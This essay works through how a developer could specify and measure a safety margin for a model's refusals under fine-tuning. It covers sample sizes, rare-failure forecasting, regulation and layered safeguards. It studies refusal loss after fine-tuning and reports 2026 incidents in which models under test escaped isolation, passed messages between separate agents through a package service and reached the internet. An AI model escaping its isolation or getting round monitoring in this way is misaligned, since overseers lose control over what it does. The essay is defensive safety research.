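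Measurements borrowed from engineering carry assumptions that may not hold for neural networks. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) examines safety integrity levels, a scale engineers use to specify how reliably a safety system must work. Engineers often call a system brittle if it works well within certain limits and badly outside them, but Lohn argues that neither is certain for deep neural networks. A margin is hard to define if the limits of the safe region are unknown.

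A knockdown factor is also reliable only if new specimens resemble old ones. Designers still use a curve based on cylinders tested between 1928 and 1960, but language models change much faster than cylinders. Llama-3.1 lost far more of its refusals than Llama-2 after full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples. Differences between the tests may explain part of that gap, but a factor measured on Llama-2 could have been badly wrong for Llama-3.1.

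## How should a safety margin for trained behaviour be specified?

No recognised standard seems to specify how much change a model's refusals must survive. To publish a safety margin, a developer would have to state what behaviour it covers, how to score that behaviour, what score counts as failure, which changes the margin allows for, and what population those changes come from. The developer would also need a bound supported by tests and a list of events that would void the result. The proposal below works through these choices for an imaginary company. It judges a design by its weakest specimens, as engineers do, but doesn't assume that the laws of buckling apply to refusals.

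### A worked specification

The company sells fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights and keeps the weights on its own computers. Before fine-tuning, the model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the specification | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and score | Harmful-compliance rate on 1,000 requests, drawn at random from a private pool and scored by one fixed judge |
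| Perturbation budget | One LoRA run of up to 470 steps, with limits on rank and learning rate |
| Population of changes | Ordinary fine-tuning jobs like those that customers submitted in the past year |
| Failure threshold | Compliance above 3%, or refusal below 97% |
| Lower bound | At least 95% of such jobs leave refusal at 97.8% or higher, with at least 90% confidence |
| Void after | A change of base model, training method, budget, kind of customer or customers' access |

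The pool should include disguised requests as well as plain ones, because some fine-tuned models refuse every plain request and still answer many disguised ones. The choice of judge also matters. The two classifiers that Wan and colleagues compared differed by nearly six percentage points on identical answers, twice the failure threshold here. The company should therefore check a sample of verdicts by hand and use the same judge throughout. It should also set a minimum for general ability, because otherwise a copy that wrote gibberish would pass as safe.

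A budget is only useful if the company can enforce it. Its service can automatically count steps and cap the learning rate, but the company can't know how far a run will move the weights until the run is over. The 470-step limit is roughly enough for three epochs on 5,000 examples in batches of 32. The budget covers a single run because a second would start from weights the first had already moved.

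The population is the easiest part to get wrong. The company has to draw past jobs at random and rerun them with the customers' own data and settings. Training on one dataset with 59 random seeds would describe only that dataset. A company with no customers yet has no past jobs to sample. It can test datasets it thinks are typical, but it then has no basis for saying what share of future jobs its result covers. NASA's factors have the same restriction, since they apply only to shells that resemble the tested ones.

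The threshold should depend on how much harm failures would do. If customers' copies receive a total of 100,000 harmful requests a month, a compliance rate of 0.1% means 100 harmful answers and a rate of 3% means 3,000. Failures on this scale might be tolerable for insults but not for weapons advice, so a real specification would set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. A test of 1,000 requests is too small to verify a very strict threshold. Even if a copy refuses all 1,000, the tester can be 95% confident only that its compliance rate is below 0.3%.

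### Which scale should the margin use?

The obvious counterpart to a knockdown factor is the refusal rate after a change divided by the rate before it, but a factor close to 1 can hide a large rise in failures. If a model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 99.9% to 97%, the factor is 0.97, yet the share it answers rises thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%. For a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests, the same factor would lower the refusal rate to 58.2%, and the share it answers would rise by less than a twentieth, from 40% to 41.8%.

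A factor of 0.97 has a clear meaning for a shell, which can still carry any load up to 97% of its former strength. Its meaning is less clear for a refusal rate, which is a frequency, because the harm comes from the failures. The company could instead report the rise in failures or use log-odds, the natural logarithm of refusals divided by failures. The first model's log-odds drop from 6.9 to 3.5 and the second's only from 0.41 to 0.33, so this scale sensibly treats the first model's change as larger. If a test finds no failures, the log-odds are infinite, and the company would have to use the upper limit on the failure rate.

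All these measures describe the model after one size of change. The company could instead look for the smallest change that causes failure by continuing each sampled job past the 470-step limit, testing the copy at intervals, and recording when compliance first exceeds 3%. If the earliest failure comes at 1,200 steps, the margin is 1,200/470, or about 2.5. This is closer to a shell test, in which engineers raise the load until the shell fails and record that load.

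The two approaches can rank models differently. Suppose one model complies with 0.2% of requests after 470 steps but 40% after 600, while another complies with 1% after 470 and stays below 3% until 5,000. The first scores better at the limit, but the second tolerates far more training beyond it. A company that enforces its limit strictly could reasonably choose the first. One that expects to raise the limit, or suspects that customers will find ways around it, should choose the second. Publishing both numbers takes little extra work once the runs are done.

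The smallest failing change depends on the failure threshold, and a margin measured in training steps at one learning rate does not carry over to another. Damage also doesn't always grow with training. When Guo and colleagues trained all of Qwen's weights, the model complied with more requests after 100 ordinary examples than after 5,000. The company therefore has to test copies partway through the permitted run as well as at the end.

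### How many modified copies are enough?

Suppose the company reruns n jobs drawn at random from the population. Each has a 95% chance of falling outside the worst 5%, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. The worst of 59 randomly modified copies therefore lies in the worst 5% of the population with 95% confidence. The calculation needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, which is useful because refusal can hold steady in most runs and collapse in a few. The number of copies rises quickly if the company wants to cover rarer cases:

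| The worst copy should lie in the worst | Copies for 95% confidence | Copies for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

By this standard, the five seeds used in several fine-tuning studies are very few. The worst of five runs has a 23% chance of falling in the worst 5% of all possible runs. We can say with 95% confidence only that it falls in the worst 45%.

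Testing each copy adds a second source of error. Suppose the worst of the 59 copies complies with 14 of the 1,000 requests, or 1.4%. Its true rate could be higher, with a 95% upper limit of about 2.2%, which gives the specification's lower bound of 97.8%. The statement about the copies and the statement about the requests each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. To reach 95% overall, the company could test 72 copies and use a stricter upper limit for the worst one, which would be about 2.3% for 14 failures in 1,000.

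The bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining copies can be. If customers run 2,000 jobs a year, 100 copies could be worse than the bound, and some of those might refuse nothing. A company that runs the training itself can address this simply by testing every finished copy before the customer can use it. The sampling bound is still useful for choosing the limits in advance. The bound matters more to a developer whose customers train the model elsewhere, since that developer may never see the finished copies.

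These numbers don't apply to an adversary, who doesn't pick changes at random. If one customer in 1,000 is malicious, a sample of 59 jobs has about a 6% chance of including a malicious customer's job. A larger sample would include more of today's malicious jobs but could still miss a method that someone invents next month. A damaging change, like the worst direction that Chen and colleagues found, can also be so rare among random changes that no sample would contain it.

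Protection against adversaries therefore needs its own line in the specification, based on a worst-case search within the budget. That line should give the lowest refusal rate found and the resources the search used, such as the number of runs and the kinds of attack. Unlike the statistical bound, this rate has no confidence level, because nobody can calculate how likely a better search is to find a lower one.

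### Can developers forecast failures too rare to appear in a test?

For the most serious harms, even one harmful answer may be unacceptable, and a deployed model may receive millions of times more requests than its developer can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from a small test. The method uses each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an attempt gets a harmful answer. Even a request the model nearly always refuses may have a small chance of succeeding on each attempt. This probability is more informative than a single refusal because it can show that one refused request came much closer to succeeding than another.

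The forecast concerns the requests with the highest probabilities. Let p(n) be the probability exceeded by only one request in n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that for large n

−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that depend on the model and the kind of request. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In practice, each tenfold rise in the number of requests shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. Suppose p is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Its base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps of the same kind take it to −2.7 and then −1.8, so the forecast is about 0.2% for 10,000 requests and 1.7% for 100,000. A request that looked almost perfectly safe in the small test would have a counterpart in the larger set that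 succeeds about once in 60 attempts.

They tested this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from at most 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with results from up to 90,000 others. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

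The direction of a forecast's error matters as much as its size when setting a safety margin, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The better method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method of fitting the curve to typical requests. A developer using the better method would still have to add a margin to the forecast, and a factor of ten would not cover every underestimate.

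Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for telltale keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single request is dangerous. A million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

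The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their requests to the model. They also held the model fixed while forecasting from a smaller set of requests to a larger one. Fine-tuning could change the highest probabilities more than the average, so the imaginary company would have to repeat the forecast on modified copies, starting with the worst. One could also try the same extrapolation across copies, to predict the worst of 5,000 from a sample of 59, but that would be a new use of the method. Ten points from such a small sample would reach well outside the tail that the theory describes.

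### What would void the margin?

A margin is specific to a model, a budget and a population, so it no longer applies when any of them changes. The training method alone can make a large difference, as Guo and colleagues found when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. If a company tested only LoRA and then offered full fine-tuning, it could not rely on the margin it had measured. The margin also doesn't carry over to a new base model, even if that model scores better before fine-tuning.

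New kinds of access to an unchanged model can invalidate its safety margin. If the company lets customers write their own system prompts, the old tests no longer match the conditions of use. If it lets them download the weights, it can no longer enforce limits on training steps and learning rate. Connecting the model to tools makes each failure more harmful, so the old threshold may be too lenient.

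The population can also drift without any decision by the company. The company can detect this by testing new copies against the old bound. If no more than 5% of copies are worse than the bound, the chance that ten or more of the next 100 are worse is less than 3%. Finding ten would therefore be a good reason to withdraw the margin and take a new sample. A new attack that beats the published search result should void the line on adversaries, but it does not affect the statistics for ordinary customers.

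### What do laws and company policies require?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a provider must assess each serious risk before release and quantify a margin that allows for gaps in earlier evaluations and for mitigations that may fall short. Providers also commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The commitments prescribe no number or unit for the margin. The margin applies to the overall risk of severe harm, so a provider could satisfy the requirement without measuring how much fine-tuning its model's refusals survive.

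The Code does allow for such measurements. Providers commit to mitigations throughout a model's life and to keeping their reports on it up to date. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognises the importance of "continuously assessing" how effective these mitigations are. Evaluating a model after an update would be a natural way to do this.

The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and these providers may instead show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

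The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules, uses similar language. In it, OpenAI promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when judging the risk that remains after mitigation. For example, when OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. It also treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do. Both rules sensibly handle uncertainty about a model's capabilities, but they don't give a margin for how well its refusals hold.

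Other parts of the framework come closer to the specification above. OpenAI says it will document why it accepts a model's risks, including foreseeable "conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", which are in effect voiding events. It will update its report if, for instance, further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. It will also consider every six months whether its most capable models need a new report.

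The six-monthly check leaves a gap because it requires no update if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". In Guo and colleagues' longest LoRA run, Llama lost many of its refusals but little general knowledge, and a covered model that changed in a similar way could pass the check. Another clause allows new tests when OpenAI has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, but someone would first have to notice the loss of refusals. Adding a fall in refusals to the list of triggers would close the gap.

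OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework*, its older internal policy, that it will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", which also leaves the size of the margin to judgement. The policy may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI does sometimes act on such judgements, and in September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

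*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares the safety policies of several developers, including Anthropic and Google. It lists two relevant features that the policies share: timetables for testing during training, before deployment and after it, and an intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities. Like OpenAI's buffer, this intention guards against missing a dangerous ability. These commitments alone would not produce a refusal margin, because a model could have the same abilities before and after an update and refuse far less often.

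The nearest thing to a complete argument for a margin is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Evidence from earlier models may therefore not cover the next one, which is again the problem of an unrepresentative population.

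### A margin in the model or safeguards around it?

A developer can also accept that refusals are fragile and rely more on other safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this approach as defence in depth. It combines the model's training with restrictions on what the model can reach, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring of its behaviour. OpenAI changes the balance between these as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't think it can yet rely on training alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. After release, the model's training and the filters matter more.

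There is a strong case for separate safeguards when the developer runs the model, because fine-tuning the model does not change a separate filter. If fine-tuning removed all of a model's refusals and a filter caught 90% of the harmful answers, users would receive the other 10%. The developer could also improve the filter without retraining the model.

These safeguards can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights and can run the model without them. A filter can also miss harm that unfolds over many harmless-looking steps. When weights are published, protection has to come from the model itself or from its lack of dangerous knowledge, even though refusal safeguards have proved unreliable in such models. The two sides of the disagreement are therefore often thinking about different forms of access.

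It is harder to determine how much protection several layers add. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the combined failure rate is still 10%, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

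Real layers probably lie between these extremes, and even a small overlap in their weaknesses can greatly increase the share of harmful requests that get through. Suppose that 98% of harmful requests are plain and 2% are cleverly disguised. The model answers 0.1% of the plain ones and 45% of the disguised ones, and a filter misses the same share of each. Each layer fails about 1% of the time overall, so multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.01% of requests would get through. The true figure is 0.4%, about 40 times higher, because the disguised requests often defeat both layers. A filter that missed 5% of all requests could be a better choice, despite its higher failure rate, if it were no more likely to miss the requests that fool the model. Only 0.05% would then get through.

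Dung and Mai looked for this kind of overlap among seven alignment techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They judged that reinforcement learning from human feedback is exposed to five of the conditions, including emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. All five also apply to two related methods, in which feedback comes from another AI or from a weaker supervisor, so combining the three would add little protection. Methods that act on a model's internal representations overlapped less with the others, so Dung and Mai suggest combining them with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. But their table lists both as exposed to dangerous generalisation from training, so the combination would still share that weakness.

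Their ratings rest on argument and a selected list of failures, not measured failure rates, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which they consider promising because these differ so much from training methods. The study therefore supports caution about stacking similar kinds of training, but is weaker evidence against separate safeguards.

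Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that safeguards outside the model can share weaknesses but can also make up for one another's failures. In July, models under test broke out of their isolation and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that they used an internal service for storing software packages both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate and to reach the internet. Two seemingly distinct barriers therefore shared a weak point. In September, a research agent got limited internet access through a flaw in the network's settings. A monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, though it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers.

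The imaginary company could measure the overlap directly. It would send the same 1,000 requests to each of its 59 modified copies with the filter switched on, and count the harmful answers that get past both the model's refusals and the filter. This count includes any tendency for the two to fail together, so the company doesn't have to assume they fail independently. The judge that scores the answers must not be the same program as the filter, or the count would omit any harm the filter misses. The company should also publish the results with the filter switched off. Without them, readers could not tell whether a good combined score came from a model that had stopped refusing, leaving the whole margin dependent on the filter.
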